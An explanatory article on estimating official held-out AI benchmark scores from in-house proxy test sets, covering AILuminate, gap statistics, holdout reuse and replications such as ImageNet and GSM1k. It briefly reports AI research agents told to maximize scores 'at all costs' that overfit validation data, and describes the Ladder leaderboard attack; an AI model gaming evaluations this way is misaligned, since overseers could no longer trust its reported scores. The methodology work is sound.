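# Predicting Held-Out Evaluation Scores from In-House Proxy Test Sets

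## What a proxy test set is and what it is meant to predict

An in-house proxy test set is a collection of questions that an AI developer builds or borrows to estimate how its model would score on an official test that the developer cannot run itself. The official test's owner or an outside evaluator runs it and produces the score that counts. The proxy-to-official gap is the proxy score minus the official score for the same model, in percentage points. A model that scores 78 percent on the proxy and 71 percent on the official test has a gap of 7 points.

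### Why official tests are secret

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web. If a test's questions are online, a later model may train on them, and its score then partly measures memory. Exposure, which many papers call contamination, means that the model has seen test questions, answers or close copies before the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to a student who has peeked at the exam paper. Test owners therefore use a held-out set, which consists of questions they keep from the model's developers.

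The College Board keeps the live questions on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, secret but publishes what the exam measures and how well it predicts college grades. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI tests. They also explain why AI tests are harder to protect. Students forget most of the questions, but a commercial model runs on its owner's servers, so the evaluator has to send every question there in full, and the company could log it. A held-out set sent this way is only semi-private, since some leakage is possible.

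The evaluator could avoid that by running the model on its own machines, but then the company would have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that companies rarely agree to this because the weights represent an enormous investment and could be misused. In a pilot, the researchers instead ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an encrypted machine designed to hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from Google. The main obstacles were legal agreements and code review, not computing. Even if this method spreads, developers still won't see the questions.

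### Why developers need a stand-in

A developer sometimes wants to know its official score when nobody can provide it. The earliest such time is before the main training run, when there is no finished model to submit. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes the usual procedure for choosing training text, in which the team trains a small model on each candidate collection and ranks the collections by the small models' results. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) adds another costly decision, whether to extend training from, say, 3,000 billion to 3,500 billion tokens (word fragments). Both papers use "proxy" for a small model or a measurement on it, rather than for a set of questions. Both kinds of proxy meet the same need, because the real score arrives only after the developer has spent the money.

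During training and tuning, the developer changes the model again and again and wants to see which answers went wrong. An official test is poor at this even when it is available. MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, returns only a final grade report from its secret safety test, with no log of individual questions, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

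Companies still need a proxy after release. Under the rules in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a company that advertises its result on the same test must keep the weights, safety features and system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) as they were during testing. If the company edits the system prompt, the new system is untested, and the company has to rely on a proxy until the next official run.

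### AILuminate's four versions

AILuminate is a good test for illustrating what a proxy consists of, because its owner, MLCommons, also supplies proxies for it. The test sends a chatbot prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. A grader made up of several language models marks each answer as violating or not. The score is the percentage of violating answers, so lower is better, and a negative gap makes the system look safer than it is.

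Ghosh and colleagues describe two English sets, practice and official, each with 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per hazard. MLCommons drew both sets at random from one pool, and the same suppliers wrote both to the same instructions. Few proxies start from such favorable conditions. MLCommons makes four versions of the test from these materials.

| Version | Prompts | Grader | Change from the version above |
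|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open-source, such as Llama Guard | |
| Offline practice | 12,000 practice prompts | Open-source | Ten times as many prompts |
| Online practice | 12,000 practice prompts | MLCommons' private grader | The grader |
| Official | 12,000 secret prompts | MLCommons' private grader | The prompts |

MLCommons' *Technical Users* page describes the demo as a tenth of the official test, but the technical paper and the benchmark's list of common questions describe it as a tenth of the practice set. The second description must be right, since the demo prompts are public and the official ones are confidential.

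MLCommons expects the offline practice version to "broadly have the same statistical performance" as the official test under most circumstances, and calls the online practice version "a very close approximation", but gives no figures with either statement. The technical paper omits all scores because the results on the website may change. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* strictly prohibit publishing demo or practice results, so a developer that has measured the gap between its practice and official scores cannot publish it.

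The random draw makes the claim plausible for the online version, at least if the developer hasn't trained on the practice prompts. It supports the claim less for the offline version, where the grader also differs. In its FAQ, MLCommons asks developers to get in touch if their official and practice grades differ significantly, and warns that training on the practice prompts would make them "diagnostically useless" as a guide to the hidden ones.

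### Score, order and pass line

"Predicting the official result" can mean predicting the score itself, which of several models will do better, or whether a model will meet a fixed threshold. A proxy can be good at one of these and bad at another. The following example uses three invented models, two invented proxies and a pass threshold of 65 percent on the official test.

| Model | Official score | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
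|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 82 | 76 |
| B | 63 | 74 | 57 |
| C | 52 | 61 | 52 |

Proxy P ranks the three models correctly, but each of its scores is off by 9 to 12 points. It puts model B well above a pass threshold that B misses on the official test. A developer could therefore use P to choose between the three models, but not to decide whether B passes.

Four measures describe this kind of agreement. The mean gap is the average of the gaps with their signs kept: 10.7 points for P and zero for Q, whose errors of +6 and −6 cancel. The mean absolute error drops the signs before averaging, which leaves P at 10.7 and gives Q 4. Q looks better on both counts. But P's error is steady, and steady errors are easy to correct. Subtract 10.7 from each of P's scores and the mean absolute error falls to 1.1, while Q has no mean gap to subtract. (Three models are far too few to rely on, and the correction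 here is checked against the same scores that produced it.)

Rank correlation compares only the order of the models. The common version, Spearman's, replaces each score with the model's rank and computes 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1, so P and Q both score 1. Swapping two models with adjacent ranks lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5 when there are three models, but only to 0.99 when there are twelve.

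A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the next model's official score with a stated probability. Suppose a developer turns a proxy score of 75 into a 90 percent interval from 60 to 68. If the method is sound, about nine in ten official scores should fall inside intervals made this way. If the pass line is 65, the interval includes both passing and failing scores, so the developer knows that the outcome is uncertain.

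Published comparisons report only some of these measures. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, has a held-out test set and a released validation set sampled by the same procedure. Across 13 models, scores on the two sets were close, differing by 0.05 points on average and 0.16 at most on the benchmark's scale, and the models ranked in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores from known ones, reports a median absolute error of 3.93 points from five known benchmarks. For order, it reports that the predictions ranked 88.0 percent of model pairs correctly when the true scores were at least two points apart, and 92.1 percent when they were at least five apart.

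Changing the test usually affects models' scores more than their ranking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a 2025 study of what benchmark results can justify, concludes that scores on ImageNet, a classic image-recognition test, do not transfer reliably to other image tests, but that models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on the others too. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows a similar pattern. Adding internal data to its public data left the ranking of models much the same, with rank correlations of 0.914 for summarizing and 0.877 for answering questions, but the scores of 77 percent and 59 percent of the models, respectively, changed by a statistically significant amount.

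A high rank correlation can still be uncertain. *RehearsalBench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.92 between 12 models' rankings on its benchmark and their rankings at forecasting the effects of real changes in companies. Resampling the real changes 2,000 times gave a 95 percent interval from 0.50 to 0.92. A correlation can also depend on which models are compared, so *SHELF* (2026), a test for library cataloguing, resamples its panel of 24 models instead.

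Agreement on rank order helps least in determining whether a model reaches a pass mark. In *K-Bench* (2026), three AI judges graded 1,602 attempts at scientific tasks by nine models. The judges' rankings agreed almost perfectly (0.955, where 1 is complete agreement). But two of the judges each scored two models at or above the 8-point mark, while the third scored none that high.

How large an error a developer can tolerate depends on how close the model is to a grade threshold. In AILuminate, for example, a grade of "Very Good" requires no more than half as many violating answers as a reference system gives. If the reference system's rate is 2 percent, the threshold is 1 percent. A system with 0.9 percent on the practice test and 1.1 percent on the official test would then drop from "Very Good" to "Good" on a gap of 0.2 percentage points. Another system with 2.6 percent on the practice test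 and 2.0 percent on the official test would get "Good" both times, even though its gap is three times as large.

### Where a gap comes from

A gap can have at least six sources.

- Chance: a model might answer 72 questions correctly in one set of 100 and 67 in another set that is equally hard.
- Harder or easier questions: a developer that builds a stand-in for a graduate chemistry exam out of undergraduate textbooks will get a flattering score.
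- Exposure: AILuminate's demo prompts are public, so a later model may have trained on them and refuse those requests while it still answers new ones like them.
- Adaptive reuse, which means choosing or tuning models by repeated looks at the same test set: Trask and colleagues cite a company that tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the top scorer, whose lead would owe something to luck.
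- A different harness, the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and spending limits: Google (2026) computed Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, with an internal version of its own harness, and another harness could give another score.
- Different grading: MLCommons tuned AILuminate's private grader to miss few violations, at the price of many false alarms, so a more lenient open-source grader may pass answers that the official one flags.

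For AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty in the score.

The last two differences call for different treatment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide advises evaluators to always keep the scoring rules and graders the same when they compare models. Prompts may vary if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because evaluators learn little about a model's abilities from a prompt that suits it badly. The effort to get that best performance is called elicitation, and an outside evaluator may put in more or less of it than the developer did.

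Several of these causes usually act at once, and they can cancel out. If exposure adds 5 points to a proxy score and harder questions take 5 away, the gap is zero and the proxy looks accurate. The next model without that exposure will then score 5 points lower on the proxy than on the official test.

So a gap alone does not show its cause, and benchmark builders differ on how much to infer from one. *NitiBench+* treats a score on the released validation set far above the held-out score as a sign that the model has seen the released questions. That suspicion is reasonable because 13 earlier models showed almost no difference between the two scores, but it is unproven. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. It found gaps from −0.8 to +9.6 points, with most models doing better on the public tasks. Those models may have seen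 the public tasks, or the public tasks may just be easier, and the paper treats the gaps as a signal for auditors rather than as evidence of contamination.

The surest way to separate the causes of a score gap is to change one thing at a time. AILuminate lets developers do this for grading. A developer can run the same 12,000 practice prompts with the open-source grader and then with the private one, and any difference in scores comes from the grader, apart from random variation in the model's answers. Moving from online practice to the official test changes only the prompts, but chance, exposure and adaptive reuse can all still contribute to any gap in scores.

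## What statistical theory says about predicting a hidden test score

A proxy works best when the developer and the official test's owner draw their questions at random from the same pool, use the same harness and grader, and test a model that has seen neither set. The two scores will still differ, because one set will happen to contain more questions that suit the model.

### Two random draws from one pool

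Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The test score is then an estimate of p, the share of the whole supply that the model would answer correctly. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and p, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n questions marked right or wrong. The proxy score and the official score both have such an error. When the errors are independent, their squares add up, so the standard error of the proxy-to-official gap is

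√(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

with n₁ proxy questions and n₂ official ones. Miller uses this rule to compare two models that answered different questions, and it works just as well for one model on two tests.

For a model with 60 percent accuracy, 100 proxy questions and 120 official ones, the two variance terms are 0.24/100 = 0.0024 and 0.24/120 = 0.0020. They add up to 0.0044, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.066, or 6.6 points. About 95 percent of chance gaps lie within 1.96 standard errors, which here is 13 points. So a 12-point gap, such as 66 percent on the proxy and 54 percent on the official test, is not good evidence that anything is wrong with the proxy.

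| Proxy questions | Official questions | Largest gap compatible with chance, at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 13.0 points |
| 1,000 | 120 | 9.3 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 12,000 | 12,000 | 1.2 points |

The size of the official test limits how accurately any proxy can predict its score. Even with unlimited proxy questions, predictions for a 120-question official test have a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

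For AILuminate the margin is much smaller, about 0.25 points at a violation rate of 1 percent. But chance alone could produce the 0.2-point gap that kept a system from getting a "Very Good" grade in the earlier example.

These margins rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars computed this way are usually much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model answers all 30 questions in a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its next 30 answers were certain to be right too. The paper recommends other methods for small tests, including Bayesian ones.

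Some of the error arises because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise, and calls the error from which questions happen to be in the test data noise. Repeating each question reduces only the prediction noise. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. Averaging two answers per question then cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. A developer can repeat questions only on its own proxy. With 100 proxy questions and a single official run of 120 questions, unlimited repeats would lower the standard error of the gap from 6.8 to 5.4 points.

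### Related questions and paired comparisons

Many tests have several questions about one passage, or the same problem in several languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so four such questions provide less information than four unrelated ones. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between results within a group. On Anthropic's models, the correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, by 1.88 on MGSM, a mathematics test in many languages, and by 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

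In the worst case, each group counts as a single question. If the 100 proxy questions come in 25 groups of four and the 120 official questions come in 30 groups of four, the standard error of the gap doubles to 13.3 points, and a gap of 26 points could be due to chance.

Comparing two models on the same questions has the opposite effect. A hard set lowers both scores, and this shared bad luck cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. With standard errors SE_A and SE_B and a correlation r between the models' results, the standard error of their difference is

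√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

If two models each score 60 percent on 100 questions, each score has a standard error of 4.9 points. The standard error of the difference between the scores is 6.9 points if the models answered different questions, and 4.9 points if they answered the same questions and their per-question results correlate at r = 0.5.

Pairing, or comparing two models on the same questions, makes it easier to predict which will do better on the official test. Let r be the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. If the models are about equally accurate and r is the same on both tests, the error in carrying over the lead from the proxy to the official test is √(2(1 − r)) times the error in carrying over one model's score. The lead therefore carries over more precisely than the score when r is above 0.5, which is one reason rankings often carry over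 to a new test better than scores do. Pairing can't narrow the gap between a single model's proxy and official scores, because the two tests share no questions.

Coding agents seem to be above that level. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Among the top thirty entries, neighbors in the ranking typically had different results on only 61 problems. At their accuracy of about 75 percent, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.67.

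But the leads between such agents are tiny. None of the 29 pairs of neighbors differed significantly, even in a paired test on all 500 problems. Liu and colleagues estimate that the smallest detectable difference on a suite of 100 tasks is roughly 17 points if the two sets of results are independent. "Detectable" normally means that a test would detect a true difference of that size 80 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, a developer with 100 tasks would miss a real improvement from 65 to 75 percent about two times in three.

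Pairing helps here too. If two agents take the same 100 tasks and get different results on 12 of them, one agent must solve at least 10 of those 12 for its lead to be statistically significant. That is a lead of 8 points, still far more than the usual difference between successive versions of a model.

### Keeping the best of many checkpoints

Developers often score many checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training) and keep the best, whose score is then likely to be too high. Suppose a developer scores 20 checkpoints on 100 questions, each checkpoint has a true accuracy of 60 percent, and their errors are independent. The standard error of each score is 4.9 points. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be too high by 4.9 × 1.87, or about 9 points, on average. The developer would see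 about 69 percent on the proxy but should expect 60 percent on the official test. The excess would be about 6 points with 5 checkpoints and about 12 with 100.

The excess is smaller when the checkpoints truly differ, because part of the winner's lead is then real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the excess over the score on a fresh test set as (1 − h²)σκ, where σ is the spread of the measured scores, κ is the 1.87 above, and h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. If true differences account for half the variance, the excess in the example falls from 9 to about 6.5 points.

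Correlated errors also reduce the excess. If the 100 questions happen to be easy for one checkpoint, they are probably easy for the other 19. This shared luck raises every score, so only the luck specific to each checkpoint helps to decide the winner. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r).

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, the image-recognition test. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the 9-point excess to just under 6 points. Checkpoints from a single training run are probably more alike, and a correlation of 0.9 would cut the excess to 3 points.

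A developer can estimate the excess from its own results. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly draw a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models on it, and record how far the winner's score on the subset exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale this excess down to match the full benchmark's size. Because each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, the method accounts for correlated errors across models.

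Xu and colleagues estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest estimate was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks. They checked their correction by picking winners on half of each benchmark and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

A simpler remedy is to choose the checkpoint on some questions and score it on others. This removes the bias but leaves fewer questions for each step. Splitting 100 questions evenly raises the standard error of the chosen checkpoint's score from 4.9 points to 6.9.

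### When each look shapes the next model

The 20 checkpoints existed before anyone scored them. The error can be larger when a developer looks at the results, changes the model and tests it on the same questions again. Mania and colleagues show that for k models chosen in advance and n test questions, the largest error grows in proportion to √(log k / n). For models chosen in response to earlier scores, it can grow as fast as √(k/n). Going from 100 models to 10,000 multiplies the error by 1.4 in the first case and by up to 10 in the second.

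*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how an attacker can get a high score on a competition leaderboard without learning anything about the subject. The attacker submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50 percent, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

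Ordinary development work can have the same effect unintentionally. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which the labels were coin flips, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. A simulated analyst built a classifier from 500 variables that seemed to predict the labels in both the training data and a holdout set of 10,000 examples. The classifier scored over 63 percent on that same holdout set.

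Dwork and colleagues' solution is the reusable holdout, which they implement with an algorithm called Thresholdout. A developer could apply it by splitting its proxy test set into an open part and a locked part.

1. The developer works freely with the open questions and submits a model for checking.
2. The software scores the model on both parts and compares the difference with a threshold, say 4 points, plus some random noise.
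3. If the difference is smaller, the software returns the score on the open part. The developer learns only that the two parts roughly agree.
4. If it is larger, the model has probably overfitted to the open part. The software returns the locked score with fresh noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

Every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen tolerance of the true score until the budget runs out. The number of locked questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks, so a developer that rarely overfits can check a very large number of models.

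The method requires blurred answers and a great deal of data. With the constants in the proof, it would need about 55 million locked questions to support 100 checks with a budget of ten and a tolerance of 5 points at 95 percent confidence. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those constants for direct use. In their experiment they chose looser settings by hand, and the algorithm prevented the false 63 percent with only 10,000 examples. But the data was artificial, and the guarantee did not apply with those settings.

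Blum and Hardt's Ladder doesn't need an open part. It stores the best score so far and compares each new model's score with it. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it publishes the old best again. With a step of 3 points and a best score of 60, the Ladder publishes 60 for a model that scores 62, and 63 for one that scores 64.2. The developer can't build on small lucky gains because the Ladder doesn't reveal them.

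The guarantee covers only the best score so far, whose error after k submissions on a test set of n questions is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce this error below the order of √(log k / n). The developer gets no score for a model that fails to improve on the best one, even when that score might be informative. The protection also weakens when several teams have separate access. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

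Withholding full scores may hinder model development less than expected. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI research agents develop models for eight datasets and told them only whether each attempt beat the previous best. These agents did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores.

The same work offers a reason why reuse usually does less harm than in the worst case. Fresh agents could largely reproduce the successful models from prompts of 32 tokens, so the first agents had mostly learned a few general choices from the test, not the quirks of particular questions. But when the agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximize the score at all costs, their validation results were more than 10 percent better than their held-out results at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

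For small proxies, though, the formal guarantees are too loose to be much use. For seven improvements in 50 attempts, Bertran and colleagues' bound is 4.7 points with 5,000 test examples, but the same formula gives 33 points with 100 examples.

REUSE, a newer method from *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), has the same difficulty. The developer learns only which changes have been accepted, and the method requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. In experiments with test sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples, it cut the share of accepted changes that were not real improvements from as much as 20.7 percent to zero, with almost no loss in final performance. But suppose a developer uses it to compare eight candidates with the current model on 100 questions, at a 5 percent error level. A candidate that differs from the current model on 12 questions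 must do better on all 12 to pass even the first round.

### Questions from different pools

Most developers can't draw questions from the official pool, so they write their own or borrow a public set. A larger proxy then only gives a more precise estimate of performance on the wrong pool.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) examines when one can estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data without knowing the correct labels. It assumes that the researcher has labeled examples from the old source and unlabeled examples from the new one. Either of two common assumptions makes an estimate possible. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Under label shift, the mix of labels changes, but the inputs with each label look the same as before.

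An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A filter marks every message that mentions a weapon as harmful. In the old data, half the messages are harmful. Of these, 90 percent mention a weapon, as do 30 percent of the harmless ones, so the filter is right 80 percent of the time. The new data is unlabeled, and the share of messages that mention a weapon has risen from 60 to 78 percent.

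One explanation is label shift. If 80 percent of the new messages are harmful, and harmful and harmless messages are worded as before, exactly 78 percent will mention a weapon and the filter's accuracy rises to 86 percent. The other explanation is covariate shift. People may mention weapons more often, while a message that mentions one is still harmful 75 percent of the time and a message that doesn't is still harmless 87.5 percent of the time. In that case the filter's accuracy falls to 78 percent. The data fit both explanations equally well, so we can't tell from them whether the filter has improved or got worse.

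Without either assumption, any accuracy is possible. For example, the filter is always wrong if every new message about weapons is harmless and every other new message is harmful. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, if the classifier can be anything, its accuracy on new data is identifiable only when the available data and the assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for how labels depend on inputs. So no method works for every kind of shift.

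The theorem also applies to the paper's own method. This method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those examples. It then predicts that accuracy on new data will equal the share of new examples above the same threshold. In the paper's experiments, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods, but it must still fail on some shifts, and the new data alone can't show which.

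A developer with a proxy usually has less information than the researcher in this theorem, because it can't see the official questions, even with the answers removed. It may know the mix of question types in the official test, though, and can then reweight its proxy results to match, which is similar to correcting for covariate shift. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of easy questions and 40 percent of hard ones correctly. It scores 68 percent on a proxy with 70 percent easy questions. If the official test is half easy and half hard, the forecast is 60 percent.

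This corrects for the mix, but it assumes that the official "hard" questions are as hard as the developer's own, which the developer can't check in advance. The developer's best evidence is how earlier models scored on both tests. Regression and item response theory (which puts models' abilities and questions' difficulties on one scale) can turn those results into a forecast, but only by assuming that the next model's scores on the two tests will be related in the same way as the earlier models' scores were.

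## Experiments that rebuild an existing test from scratch

Some researchers have written a second version of an existing test using the same method and given both versions to the same models. The old public test stands in for the proxy and the new unseen one for the official test, so the gap is the old score minus the new one. These researchers could read the original questions while writing the new ones, an advantage that developers usually lack.

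### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The best-known rebuild comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning models on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has photos in 1,000. Many suspected that the models had adapted to those specific test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for each dataset and retested models from the preceding decade.

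For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 2,000 new images from the collection that had supplied the originals, and two team members labeled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Crowd workers then saw 48 pictures at a time and selected those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. In every category, the researchers picked ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

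All models scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed.

| Test | Model | Old score | New score | Gap | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
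| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance accounts for only about one point of the drop in scores. The rest could come from tuning on the old test images or from some systematic difference between the old and new images. Later models lost the least, but if tuning were the main cause, they should have lost the most, because they come from more rounds of tuning. The new ImageNet score was close to 1.11 times the old score minus 20.2, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the formula was 1.69 times the old score minus 72.7. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might still have inflated every model's old score by the same amount.

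They got stronger evidence for the second explanation by changing how they chose pictures from the same Flickr pool. When they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average ImageNet gap shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. When they took the ten most often selected pictures in each category, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. The labels were correct in all three sets, yet changing the selection rule moved accuracy by about 14 points.

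### How noise made the new images harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the close match between crowd workers' ratings of the new and original ImageNet sets was misleading. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the original, which suggested that the two were about equally easy.

Ten workers give only a rough measure of how recognizable a picture is. The original pictures had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr candidates included many unclear ones. A Flickr picture that eight of ten workers selected was therefore more likely to have benefited from luck than an original picture with the same rating was. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins. If you flip many fair coins ten times each and keep those that land heads every time, their record matches that of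 rigged coins that always land heads, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

According to the paper's formula, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set resembles the original pictures and the rest resembles the unfiltered candidates, where n is the number of workers per picture and α and β describe how quality varies among the candidates. If α and β are both 2, ten workers per picture leave 29 percent of the new set no better than the unfiltered candidates, and 40 workers leave 9 percent.

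The researchers then had 40 new workers rate each picture. The old pictures averaged 85.2 percent and the new ones 80.7 percent. Correcting for this difference, and for the noise that remained even with 40 workers, cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. So most of the drop came from the way Recht's team had selected pictures. The slope of the line relating new scores to old ones also fell, from 1.13 to 1.01, so there is no longer clear evidence that better models lose less. The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptive reuse, from other differences between the pictures, or from noise that the correction did not remove.

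A developer can make the same mistake with text. Suppose it wants proxy questions that a reference model solves half the time, so it runs the model four times on each candidate question and keeps those the model solves twice. If most candidates are very hard, many of the questions it keeps will be hard ones on which the model got lucky, and the proxy will be harder than intended. The developer could detect this by running the reference model again on the chosen questions.

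### Accuracy on the line

Recht's team offer a simple model of how the scores can change so much while the order stays the same. Each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy on the set is

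Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, turns accuracy into a straight-line function of skill. This is true of both test sets, so the two probit scores also lie on a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new) = u·Φ⁻¹(old) + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1),

where 1 marks the old set and 2 the new one. If the new images are harder but equally varied, u is 1 and every model loses the same amount on the probit scale. The CIFAR-10 results come close to this. The best model's fall from 98.4 to 95.5 percent and the random-features model's fall from 85.6 to 73.1 are both a loss of about 0.45 on that scale. In percentage points, the second loss is four times as large. A gap that shrinks near the top of the scale therefore doesn't show that the better models cope better with new images, and a developer shouldn't subtract the same number of points from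 every proxy score.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines on a much larger scale, with more than 3,000 trained models. For 219 models on the old and new ImageNet sets, a line on the probit scale explained 99.6 percent of the variation in new scores. Lines also fitted well when the new data came from another source. For satellite images from later years, a line explained 98.4 percent of the variation. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data generally moved it along the line rather than off it.

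The pattern has serious exceptions. In Camelyon17, models detect tumors in tissue images, and the new test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95 percent accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on the new one. The pattern also failed when the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, and when they split a set of wildlife photos in one particular way. When they split the same photos another way, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

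Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can do worse on new data when the training data is noisy and contains many irrelevant features. A developer therefore can't assume that the two accuracies will rise together, and a new model trained differently from earlier ones may not fit the line they form.

### GSM1k: new arithmetic problems

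Language models may also have been exposed to the test questions. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version, GSM1k, which people wrote without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. After a quality audit and a final cut to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's, 1,205 of the 2,108 problems remained.

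The two sets seem well matched. Shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new ones may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predates GSM8K also each scored about the same on both sets, but models that old are so poor at arithmetic that this is weak evidence.

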